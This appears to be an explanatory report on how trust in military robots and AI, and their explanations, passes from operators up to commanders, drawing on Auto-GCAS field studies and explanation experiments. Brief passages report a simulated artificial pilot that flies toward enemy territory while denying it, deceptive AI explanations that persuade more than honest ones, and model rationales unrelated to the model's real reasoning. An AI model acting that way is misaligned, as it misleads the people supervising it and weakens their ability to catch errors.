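An experiment for the Army Research Laboratory studied this question with 22 three-person teams in the video game Minecraft. The participants came from a university and the surrounding community, and hardly any had served in the military. In each team, two members, Blue 1 and Blue 2, each supervised a robotic vehicle on a reconnaissance mission, while hidden experimenters performed the vehicles' autonomous functions. The third member, Blue 6, coordinated the mission over a video call, using a shared map and the operators' reports.

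In the third of six phases, one vehicle broke down and the other had to help it. Blue 1's trust rating for their own vehicle fell from 6.14 to 4.95 out of 7, and Blue 2's fell from 6.45 to 5.64. Trust in the vehicles had recovered by the fifth phase. Trust in the team barely moved when the vehicle broke down (6.50 and 6.18 in that phase) and did not change significantly over the experiment.

Blue 2's vehicle broke down in 18 of the 22 teams, yet Blue 1's trust fell further. Perhaps Blue 1 saw the other vehicle fail and began to doubt their own, or resented the detour to rescue it. The analysis found no reliable three-way link between role, phase and who or what participants were rating, so the difference between the operators may also be due to chance.

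Blue 6 was the only member who knew the vehicles entirely through other people, much like the squad leader. Both operators consistently rated Blue 6 highly, between 6.3 and 6.7. But the researchers analysed only the operators' answers, so the results don't show how much Blue 6 trusted the vehicles, or whether the operators ever raised their doubts on the video call.

McNeese, Demir and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, found a less encouraging pattern among 44 university students. Each pair of students acted as navigator and photographer for a simulated remotely piloted aircraft, while a trained experimenter posed as an artificial pilot with a limited vocabulary. The three communicated only by text. Over ten missions, the teams dealt with failing displays, a pilot that misunderstood them and a cyberattack.

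Members of low-performing teams trusted the artificial pilot less than members of medium-performing teams did, and trusted each other less than members of high-performing teams did. Low performers averaged 4.00 out of 5 when asked whether they wished they could keep an eye on their human teammate, compared with 2.50 for high performers. Trust in the artificial pilot fell from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second.

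The study does not establish that distrust spread from the machine to the people, because every team had the same artificial pilot and there was no all-human team for comparison. Low trust may have hurt performance, or failure may have made the students trust everyone less. McNeese and colleagues leave the direction open in one place but write elsewhere that low trust causes performance problems. The paper also defines the rating scale inconsistently, with 5 meaning strong disagreement in one place and strong agreement in another. McNeese and colleagues use the second definition to interpret the results, and the findings would reverse under the first.

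The drop in trust may also have been justified. In the last ten minutes of the final mission, the attack made the artificial pilot fly toward enemy territory while denying it. Only 41 percent of teams overcame the attack. The students filled in the second questionnaire soon afterwards, and any who had noticed the attack had good reason to trust the pilot less.

### Pilots and the stories of saved aircraft

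The best evidence on how trust spreads through a real military force comes from American F-16 pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and hands control back. It is meant for pilots who are disoriented or have lost consciousness under heavy acceleration. Pilots can switch it off, so it can only protect them if they trust it enough to leave it on.

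Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, who were the system's first users and had seen it work in flight. They trusted it mainly because it rarely intervened without need, and also because it was reliable and flew a pull-up they knew from their training. Two arrows on the cockpit display, called chevrons, moved toward each other as a collision approached and helped pilots anticipate when the system would act.

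Pilots in ordinary squadrons had to start with much less. They initially disliked a technology that took full control of the aircraft, according to Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of a field study of F-16 pilots, and *Trust Research in AFRL* (Air Force Research Laboratory; Lyons, 2021) summarises all three years.

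| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Varied widely, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high, almost without exception |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Stories | Many, good and bad | Saves known throughout the community | Saves very well known |

In the first year, few pilots had experienced an activation, many were confused about the system, and some units flew with it off. An early save raised trust considerably. It may have been the save of an F-16 in Syria, which Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes as the first aircraft the system saved. Lyons says the tipping point came in the second year, when the system saved a student pilot and other pilots could watch the save on video. By the third year the video had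 become, in his words, "kind of legendary".

The student was probably the foreign trainee described in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The trainee lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the system recovered the aircraft. *Automation saves another pilot*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, reports that the Air Force released declassified cockpit footage of the incident. With footage, pilots in other squadrons can see what the system did instead of only hearing the story in a bar.

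Stories were one of several influences. The activation rate, which probably means the share of pilots who had experienced an activation, more than tripled. The system also became part of pilot training, and a fix for its unnecessary interventions was on the way. Lyons says performance was the main driver of trust in the second year. Fewer pilots took part each year, and those who did may have been keener. No group of pilots was kept from hearing the stories, so the study can't show how much trust they added.

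The system was good, so the stories probably moved most pilots toward calibrated trust. Similar stories about a worse system could have misled them, because pilots it failed to save usually wouldn't have survived to describe the failure. Pilots also can't learn from a story about a save how often the system intervenes unnecessarily. Test-pilot researchers worried about excessive trust from the beginning. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively.

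Explanations played some part. Early errors left pilots uncertain, and Lyons notes that the key was "attribution & technical information", which presumably means knowing what had caused an error and whether it could happen again. The test community's reputation also helped, because a squadron pilot who heard that testers had found the cause of a fault could take their word for it without understanding the engineering.

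### Retelling an explanation

None of these studies gave an explanation to one team member and then examined what reached the others. Guo's pairs exchanged only a number, and the crew studies did not track explanations from person to person. The Auto-GCAS researchers recorded that stories spread, but not which technical details spread with them. None of the studies tested whether a retold explanation helps a teammate catch errors, with soldiers or anyone else.

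A hypothetical case shows why a teammate who relays a robot's reports would need to include its confidence in each one. Suppose the robot reports 100 buildings safe. It has high confidence in 80 of them and is right about 76, and low confidence in the other 20 and is right about ten. If the corporal tells the squad leader only that the robot is right 86 percent of the time, she is accurate, but he can't tell which reports are more doubtful. If he accepts every report, he will enter 14 dangerous buildings. If she passes on the robot's confidence each time and he has the 20 doubtful buildings searched first, he will enter only four dangerous buildings without warning, though ten of the searches will be unnecessary.

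The useful part is the robot's doubt about this particular building, which is probably also the part most likely to get lost. A tired corporal on a crowded radio net has good reason to shorten "safe, but the camera couldn't see behind two doors" to "safe". A dramatic story, such as the one about the man the robot once found in a cupboard, spreads without any such effort. A unit could require operators to pass on the robot's confidence and its main doubt with every report, or send both straight to the squad leader's tablet. The chevrons work the second way, since every F-16 pilot sees them and nobody has to describe them. But sending every robot's doubts to the squad leader gives him more to read while he is leading a squad.

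Researchers could test these options with the scout-robot task from Wang and colleagues' experiments. One participant would see the robot's explanation and radio a report to a second, who would decide whether to enter. Other participants in the second role would receive either the explanation directly or only the verdict. Comparing how well each group distinguished right reports from wrong ones would show how much the retelling reduced accuracy, and recordings of the radio traffic would show which details were lost.

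The corporal also can't tell the squad leader what the robot tends to miss if she hasn't learned it herself. Watching the confidence figure may leave her worse at naming the robot's faulty parts, as it did Wang's military students.

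## Do explanations still work by the time they reach a superior commander?

When the captain in the invented case approved the move, he had read one line about the building. The robot's explanation may have helped the corporal decide whether to believe the robot, but probably only the word "safe" reached the captain. An explanation can still help him if it makes the corporal a better judge of the robot, and so makes her reports more reliable, or if enough of it reaches him to reveal an error she missed. No experiment described here passes an explanation through an operator to an officer, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of some arithmetic, what officers and officials say they trust, and how volunteers behaved when they supervised machines in a laboratory.

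### What changes on the way up

The corporal had eleven minutes to follow the search and weeks of experience with the robot, but the captain has a few seconds between other messages and may have seen the robot once, at a demonstration. If each of his three platoons has two robots, he is responsible for six, and a battalion commander with four such companies is responsible for 24. Neither officer can see the stairs or the corporal's tablet, so both depend on what someone below them chose to report.

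Armed forces want to make these decisions even faster. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, describe an American concept, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which would connect the sensors of every service in one network. A major goal is to cut the time for combat decisions from days to hours, and McCarthy and colleagues expect commanders to need AI teammates to achieve this.

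AI systems can also produce more advice than a commander has time to read. ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI From the Battlefield to the Back Office* (2026) reports that two companies' AI systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battle problems within an hour during Air Force experiments in 2025. A commander reading them all in an hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team developing the Air Force's battle management system, welcomed the range of options and said that machines would help to show risks and possible gains and losses in the next experiment. But if software picks the few options a commander sees, he may need to know why it rejected the others more than why it kept those.

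Commanders usually know more than operators about the rest of the battle. The captain may have heard that the enemy in this district hides under thermal blankets. He can then see at once that the robot's main reason, "no heat sources", is weak, but only if the corporal's report includes that reason as well as the verdict.

### Who needs which explanation

Two papers from a research alliance funded by the American and British defence establishments consider who an explanation is for. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a machine-learning system by role. Creators build or own the system, operators work with it directly, and executors make decisions using its output. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose information trained the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. In this scheme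 the corporal is an operator and the captain is an executor. The soldiers walking under the windows are decision-subjects, though their squad leader is also an executor if he is free to choose another route.

Tomsett and colleagues argue that whether a system is interpretable depends on the role and purpose of the person trying to understand it. The table applies that idea to the infantry company.

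| Person | Decision | Information that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to accept, check or refuse this report | What each sensor detected, how confident the robot is, and what it couldn't see |
| Leader of a neighbouring unit | Whether to act on the report, and with what precautions | The robot's confidence about this building and its main doubt |
| Superior commander | Whether to commit people | What "safe" covers, the main doubt, who checked the report, and how well that person catches errors |
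| Headquarters staff | Which robots to send where, and which to withdraw | Error rates by type of building and software version, and which reports share a source |
| Later investigator | What went wrong and who could have prevented it | The full log, the explanation on the screen at the time, and what each person passed on |

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) proposes serving several of these people from one record by dividing the explanation into layers. The traceability layer links the explanation to what happened inside the model. The justification layer relates the inputs to the output in terms a user can follow. The assurance layer refers to policies or rules, to give people confidence that the system generally does the right thing. For the scout robot, the layers might be the undisturbed-dust reading, the sentence "nobody has used the stairs",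 and a note that the search covered all but two of the rooms required by company rules. The captain could read only the note and open the other layers if the two rooms worried him.

Because the layers are linked, an investigator could check whether the captain's sentence matched what the software had computed, which wouldn't be possible if a separate program had written him a plausible summary. Preece and colleagues divide people into developers, theorists, ethicists and users, though, which puts the corporal and the captain in the same group. But the captain has much less time to open a second layer, and may not know that he should. Both papers are conceptual and don't test whether people make better decisions with explanations designed for their role.

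The investigator's needs can also take priority over the commander's. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, warns that if lawyers and compliance officers define trust, it will probably mean explainability and some form of human approval. The essay calls these goals important but argues that the resulting investments would do more to ensure that someone can reasonably be blamed than to help soldiers win. That may be too harsh, since a log of what the robot missed can also help engineers repair it. But a captain with ten seconds to decide can't use a complete log, so an army could satisfy its investigators without helping him.

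### What the corporal's word is worth

Usually the captain will have the robot's verdict and the corporal's agreement with it. How much her agreement should reassure him follows from the earlier example of 100 recommendations. Before hearing from her, he knows only that the robot is right 80 percent of the time. If she accepts a share *a* of its right outputs and a share *b* of its wrong ones, then:

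P(output is right, given that she accepts it) = 0.80*a* / (0.80*a* + 0.20*b*)

In this example, 80 percent of the system's outputs are right. With explanation A, she accepts 95 percent of right outputs and 90 percent of wrong ones, so about 81 percent of the outputs she accepts are right (0.76 / 0.94). With explanation B, she accepts 90 percent of right outputs and 20 percent of wrong ones, so about 95 percent of the outputs she accepts are right (0.72 / 0.76).

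| What the captain can conclude | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the output is right if she accepts it | 86% (64 of 74) | 81% (76 of 94) | 95% (72 of 76) |
| Chance the output is wrong if she refuses it | 38% (10 of 26) | 33% (2 of 6) | 67% (16 of 24) |

Her agreement was the only check he had, and Explanation A has made it nearly worthless to him, even though he never saw the explanation. He would have learned more from her if she had seen no explanation at all. The change may look like an improvement to him, because she now endorses more reports and probably sounds surer of each one.

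The corporal's refusals are still more informative than her agreement. Even with explanation A, a refusal raises the chance that the robot is wrong from 20 to 33 percent, while her agreement raises the chance that it is right by only one percentage point. A captain who has stopped listening when she agrees should therefore still take her rare refusals seriously.

The robot's accuracy in the situation matters as much as her judgement. If it is right about only half the buildings with steel doors, her agreement raises the chance that a report is right from 50 percent to 82 percent with explanation B and to 51 percent with explanation A. A captain who knows only that the robot's overall accuracy is 80 percent would be too confident in both cases.

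Agreement from several people can be even more misleading. Suppose three operators each judge as well as the corporal does with explanation B. If their errors are unrelated and all three accept an output, about one such output in 370 is wrong. But if they all relied on the same explanation and it led them to the same answer, their agreement is no more reliable than one person's judgment, and about one in 19 is wrong. Real operators would probably fall somewhere in between, since one of them may also have noticed a light in a window. A lieutenant who passes on the corporal's "yes" without checking anything adds no evidence, even though the captain now has the report from an officer.

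The captain's behaviour can make the corporal's agreement less informative. If he has obviously decided to cross the street, she may become more willing to accept the system's outputs, right or wrong. Suppose she normally accepts 90 percent of right outputs and 20 percent of wrong ones, and his impatience raises those rates to 97 and 60 percent. The chance that an output she accepts is right then falls from 95 percent to 87 percent. He would do better to ask for her opinion before he reveals his own.

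The commander will rarely know the operator's acceptance rates, but he could estimate them by planting wrong reports in training. If she catches 16 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 56 and 94 percent. Assuming she still accepts 90 percent of right reports, a report she accepts would have an 89 to 98 percent chance of being right. That range is wide, but 20 planted errors would probably be enough to identify an operator who accepts nearly everything.

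### What senior people say they trust

The closest evidence about people at the top comes from British intelligence. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) studied how to convey AI-derived intelligence, and its uncertainty, to senior decision-makers. According to the UK Government, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study.

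Decision-makers were more prepared to trust this intelligence when interpretable sources that didn't use AI supported it, according to a summary of the findings published by techUK (2024), a technology trade association. Looking for a second source is sensible only if the sources are independent. Suppose an AI system analyses intercepted calls and predicts that an enemy brigade will move tonight, and a human analyst predicts the same. If the analyst relied on the same calls, both could be wrong because one enemy officer lied on the telephone.

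The CETaS study also found that technical knowledge of AI varied greatly among decision-makers. An explanation that suits one minister or general may therefore mean little to another. Participants repeatedly suggested that decision-makers would need to understand the basics of AI, its current capabilities and how it is tested before basing important decisions on it. The study recommends that Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment develop guidance on conveying uncertainty, with standard terms for the limitations of AI.

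Standard terms would help most if they distinguished uncertainty about the situation from doubt about whether the machine is working properly. A scout robot with a broken camera can still display a high confidence figure, so "probably safe" could describe its report as well as one from a robot whose camera works. The captain might accept the remaining risk if the camera works, but he should discount the confidence figure if he suspects the camera is faulty.

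*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment that Paul Lushenko of the U.S. Army War College ran in October 2023 with officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges. In a conjoint experiment, a researcher randomly varies several features of a hypothetical system to see which ones change people's ratings. Lushenko found that technical, operational and oversight considerations together shaped officers' trust in AI for strategic-level deliberations. He describes this as the first experimental evidence on military trust in AI during crisis escalation.

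Lushenko (2024) also studied trust in machines as battlefield partners. In *Trust but verify*, written for the Brookings Institution, he reports that service members questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-peer adversary. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. In the Modern War Institute version of *Trust but verify*, he reports nearly 100 usable responses, with nine randomised scenarios per person, for more than 800 observations. Lushenko says this gives the survey strong statistical power, but that its convenience sample does not represent the American military.

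The repeated scenarios are good evidence about what makes the same officer trust one system more than another. They reveal less about how officers differ from each other, because 800 answers from 100 people are still a sample of only 100. The sample suits the subject, since war colleges prepare officers for senior posts. But the officers rated systems on paper and did not receive explanations of particular outputs and decide whether to accept them, so the surveys can't show whether an explanation would help an officer catch an error.

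Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, put more weight on the organisation around the commander. Their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on existing research and interviews with experts and users from defence, universities and industry. They argue that resolving problems with data and interpretability is not enough, because commanders and operators need to trust the organisation that uses an AI system as well as the system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs. They consider trust in the organisation the hardest part and arguably the most critical, and they would rethink commanders' training and careers and the size, location and composition of headquarters.

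Balis and O'Neill want future commanders to understand artificial teammates well enough to work with them and challenge them, but they did not measure whether commanders who understood more would challenge them more successfully. Their emphasis on the organisation fits the arithmetic, since the value of the corporal's word depends on who trained her, how often she practised on wrong reports, and whether she dares to say no. They also claim that more human oversight of the technology will not prevent misuse. The arithmetic supports this claim when the corporal uses explanation A, but not when she uses explanation B.

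McCarthy and colleagues surveyed 12 employees of Sonalysts, their own company, to help design a simulated task for research on training human-AI teams. All 12 had military backgrounds and experience of command and control. Half thought that teams under the new American concept would be hierarchical, and three more described mostly parallel teams with a clear director. Five said they didn't know how such teams were structured. One expected decisions to become more centralised, which would mean that officers far from the machines made more of them.

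The respondents thought the simulation should support "teams of teams", with plenty of spoken, written and face-to-face communication. Researchers could use it to follow an explanation through several levels of command, which they can't do with one participant and one robot. But the survey was about designing the simulation, and the answers are opinions from a single company.

### Volunteers who supervise machines

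A master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style to a Human Team* (Kap, 2022), comes closer to testing explanations for a leader. In the experiment, 46 participants led a simulated search-and-rescue team that included an artificial agent. People had ranked explanation styles for six situations in an earlier questionnaire. In one condition, the agent used the styles that ranked best for a team leader, and in the other it picked styles at random.

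Leaders who received the adapted explanations trusted the agent significantly more. They also found it easier to understand, were more satisfied with its explanations, and felt that it was more aware of them as users. Kap could not conclude that the adapted explanations improved team performance or situation awareness, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement. The improvements it did detect were all in what people reported about the agent.

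Even these results are hard to interpret, because the comparison was with an agent that changed its style at random, which may irritate listeners in any role. A consistent style designed for someone else might have worked just as well for leaders, but there was no third group to test this. People had also ranked the adapted styles highest, so it is not surprising that participants liked them. Finally, participants heard from the agent directly, while the captain has to rely on the corporal's account.

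Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, recorded how supervisors divided their attention. Sixty volunteers from the community, aged 19 to 61, watched a small robot cross a map about a metre wide while they played the video game Snake on a laptop. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered certain squares, such as comets on a map of space. Half were told beforehand that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares, and the others were told only to press the button. Each person supervised the same robot three times, but the researchers changed its coloured tape to make it pass for three different robots. One crossing had no error, one had an early error and one had an error near the end.

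Players couldn't pause Snake, so Rosenthal and Carter took slower or clumsier play as a sign that someone was watching the robot. During errors in the first two trials, people who had been given the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer games, which suggests that they were watching the robot less. By the third trial the explanation no longer made a significant difference, presumably because everyone had learned what to expect. The trust questionnaires showed no difference, even between crossings with and without errors.

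Rosenthal and Carter interpret the extra attention to the game as trust, and conclude that an explanation can counteract a robot's novelty. An officer might worry that supervisors looked away while the robot was making errors. But participants seem to have let their game suffer rather than miss an error, so the explanation may have freed their attention without causing them to miss many more errors. Participants who received the explanation also knew that entering the squares was a mistake, while the other group had to guess. The difference between the groups may therefore come partly from understanding the task.

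The fading effect could matter more for a captain than for a corporal. The corporal will soon have seen the robot work dozens of times, and the first briefing will count for little. A captain who sees it twice a year may still be relying on that briefing long afterwards. This is an inference from results with volunteers and a toy robot, and an experiment with officers could easily contradict it.

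### What American officers and officials said in 2026

Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, argued in July 2026 that people should let AI make even lethal decisions once they are confident that it makes them better than a person does (Military Times, *'Let the AI do it'*, 2026). He wanted the Air Force to verify that systems do what their designers intended and to give operators plenty of practice. He also suggested using simulations to see whether operators' interventions were necessary. The results would give a commander better evidence of how well operators were doing than the operators' own account.

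Kendall's own confidence came partly from a flight in an F-16 that an AI system controlled. He judged the system as good as the experienced pilot in the opposing aircraft, and was impressed by how reliably it climbed when it reached the minimum altitude. Few people so senior get this direct experience. But one successful flight is little evidence of how often the system fails, and a commander who has been on such a flight may be harder to persuade when an operator reports a problem.

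Speakers at the Air and Space Cyber Conference in September 2026 discussed trust in AI for defence against drones. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) quotes company executives, not Air Force leaders. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, said that trust in a system is crucial when people have only seconds to respond to a mass of drones. He wanted humans to approve the system's decisions at first, and eventually to start the process and then step out of it. His company has an interest in that trust, but the time pressure he described is real. A battle captain with a few seconds can't read an explanation, so explanations will have to help during training.

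In Defense One's *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) reports that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions to make leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents. Permissions matter because a commander has to decide in advance what an agent may do without approval. However, comfort is a risky aim, because explanation A would also make an operator comfortable.

On a panel reported in Air & Space Forces Association's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, Air Force general Luke Cropsey set out a five-year vision of "high trust human machine teams". He also argued, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, for restricting what AI does, at least initially, so that operators still have a fairly good intuition of what its results should look like and can second-guess it. If he is right, giving agents broader tasks will tend to make an operator's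 endorsement less reliable, unless explanations or training make up for the lost intuition.

Army Cyber Command is already deciding how much autonomy to give its own AI agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads it, said on 12 October 2026 that humans check the agents' work daily and retrain the agents where necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command gradually gives the agents more autonomy as they demonstrate what they can do, though for now a human remains involved in all their work. Eubank gave no figures for how many errors the checkers catch or miss. If the checkers accept nearly everything because the agents' explanations sound reasonable, the record will contain few corrections, and he could take that as a reason to give the agents more autonomy.

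## When does an explanation only reassure?

Explanation A in the invented example led the operator to accept more of the machine's outputs, including wrong ones. Researchers have found similar effects in real people, nearly all of them civilians working at a screen. An explanation may contain no information, or it may be as persuasive for a wrong answer as for a right one. An explanation written by a language model may also describe reasoning that had little to do with the answer.

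### Reasons with nothing in them

In a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, an experimenter asked to go ahead of people about to use a photocopier. When the experimenter had five pages to copy and gave no reason, about 60 percent agreed. Adding "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, raised this to 93 percent, and a real reason, being in a rush, raised it to 94 percent. But when the experimenter had 20 pages to copy, 24 percent agreed with or without the empty reason, compared with 42 percent for the real one.

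Langer called such empty reasons "placebic". Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested them in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people in a laboratory used a software prototype that gave nutrition advice. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and the third saw sentences that looked like explanations but gave no reasons. People who saw the empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who saw the real ones.

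With only about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between real and empty explanations. It also measured what people said about the system, and following nutrition advice is a small request. The photocopier study suggests that people examine a reason more carefully when more depends on it, so a soldier might not be satisfied with "safe, because all search criteria were met". But a tired soldier who reads that line for the fortieth time may well stop noticing that it contains no information about the building.

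### Good arguments for wrong answers

Most explanations contain some information, and many are persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reported the best-known experiment on how this affects decisions. They recruited 1,626 online workers in the United States, with about 100 in each condition after screening. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative. Others answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. An AI system recommended an answer each time, and participants earned bonuses for correct answers.

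The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84 percent on the reviews and 65 percent on the law school questions). In earlier experiments that seemed to show a benefit from explanations, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87 percent of the time. As in the invented example, agreeing more often with a much more accurate AI raises people's scores even if they catch fewer of its errors.

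Every participant who had the AI's help saw its confidence in each answer, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the software highlighted the words or sentences that supported the AI's answer. For the law school questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each possible answer, taking care to match the tone and length of the explanations in a test-preparation book. Wrong recommendations therefore came with arguments that looked as good as those for right ones.

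On the beer reviews, participants were right 82 percent of the time on their own, 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw the main type of explanation. The last two figures do not differ significantly, and explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on the other tasks either. Better-written explanations for the reviews didn't change this. Explanations generally helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

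Participants still liked some of the explanations. The table compares people who saw only the AI's confidence with people who saw explanations written by a researcher. When the AI was unsure, these explanations also gave the case for the second most likely answer.

| Found the AI's assistance useful | Confidence only | With written explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 57% | 70% |
| Book reviews | 49% | 65% |
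| Law school questions | 45% | 63% |

Users would have favoured the explanations in a survey even though the explanations did not make people's answers significantly more accurate, which is close to what it means for an explanation only to reassure.

The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw its explanation did about 5 percent better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on books, so participants may have learned to ignore the AI. Something similar could happen if a scout robot labels a building safe while a soldier can see a man in the window, but it is much less likely when she can see the building only through the robot.

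In the faulty scout robot experiment, explanations did help people reject wrong reports. The results may differ because the silent robot in that experiment gave no confidence figure, whereas the AI in this one gave a figure to everyone it helped. Together, the experiments suggest that it is useful to show people how uncertain a particular answer is, and that adding an argument for the answer may help little more.

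Newer work mostly supports the view that explanations can mislead, though not always by making people accept more AI recommendations. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (August 2026) described a *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and laypeople, which indicated that explaining an AI's recommendation may do more harm than good in some situations. Physicians are trained for their task, so professional experience may not be enough protection against this harm.

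Explanations can also lead people to reject advice without making better decisions. De-Arteaga, Schoeffer and Kühl had an AI system guess from short biographies whether people were teachers or professors. According to *When Should Humans Override AI?* from the McCombs School of Business, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanation highlighted words related to gender, but their decisions became neither more accurate nor fairer.

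### Longer answers

Language models can write as much explanation as anyone asks for. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had participants read a model's answers and estimate how likely each was to be right. Longer explanations made participants more confident, although the longer answers were no more accurate.

Explaining more doesn't always increase trust in a system. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studies software agents that plan with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Full explanations of an agent's behaviour lowered trust in it compared with no explanation. Contrastive explanations, which explain why the agent did one thing rather than another, led to higher trust than full ones. The paper speculates that the full explanations were too long or complex. It also cites an experiment by Kaptein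 and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendation, perhaps because the explanations repeated things people already knew.

How readers respond to a long answer may depend on whether they can check it. Those who can't may take its length as a sign of knowledge or effort, while those who already understand the situation may find it irritating. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI fact-checking of health claims, cites earlier findings that plausible advice can lead people to trust wrong information, especially when they know little about the subject. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that false explanations can persuade people more than honest ones and strengthen belief in misinformation.

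If this is right, a long, fluent explanation is riskier for the captain than for the corporal, who may notice that it doesn't mention the doors the robot has trouble with. But none of these experiments compared people at different levels of a military hierarchy.

### Screeners who stopped overruling the AI

In late August and early September 2026, several trade outlets reported that AI explanations can make decisions worse. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, described a loss of "productive overrides", cases where a person correctly rejects a wrong recommendation. The reports were based on *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues. Unlike most studies of explanations, it was a field experiment, in which people judged applications submitted to a real competition.

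The competition was a 2024 challenge on health equity run by MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the design. Seventy-two experts and 156 other screeners decided which of 48 proposals should advance. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers assigned the conditions and proposals at random, so differences between the groups probably come from the AI's help.

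That version reports that screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 points more often when it gave a rationale than when it gave only a recommendation. The rationale made no significant difference on criteria they could check against facts. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

The researchers later compared the screeners' decisions with in-depth evaluations by experts. The blog Ethical Psychology reprints the abstract of this version, which covers 3,002 decisions. Screeners with AI help were 19 points more likely to agree with the AI, especially when it recommended rejection. Both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than no help, but adding rationales did not improve decisions more than recommendations alone, and it may have led screeners to reject more of the promising proposals.

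The press reports from 2026 describe a stronger result. In the passages that Wright quotes, recommendations alone improved decision quality, but recommendations with rationales did not. People seemed to treat the rationale as a substitute for checking the proposal. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the same research, gives agreement rates of 54 percent without AI and roughly 75 percent with AI recommendations, whether or not they included rationales. If those figures are right, the rationales seem to have changed which recommendations screeners followed, in particular by making wrong rejections more convincing, but did little to raise overall agreement.

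The first version used mouse clicks to measure how closely screeners engaged with the AI's advice, and one of its findings fits poorly with this. When the AI failed a proposal on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale. But screeners chose how much to click, and someone who already doubts a recommendation will probably look at it longer. A rationale could give a few sceptics something to dispute and still persuade most people to stop checking. In the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux describes a "human oversight paradox" in which explanations meant to help people supervise the AI made them more likely to follow it.

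The study counted a decision as wrong if it disagreed with a panel of experts, who can be mistaken about a young enterprise. The screeners were also civilians who risked little by rejecting a proposal. A company commander who rejects a plan to cross a street may have to justify that decision to his battalion within hours. A machine's well-written case for caution may therefore persuade him less than it persuaded the screeners, and its case for going ahead may persuade him more.

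Removing explanations would not be a simple solution. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who could use an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought the predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal discrimination. In a secondary experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these improved their decisions. Some people may avoid an explanation because it might require them to change their minds.

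### Reasoning that did not produce the answer

Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 produced both its recommendations and its reasons in the screening experiment by predicting likely text. The reasons were plausible arguments for a recommendation, but they did not show what had happened inside the model.

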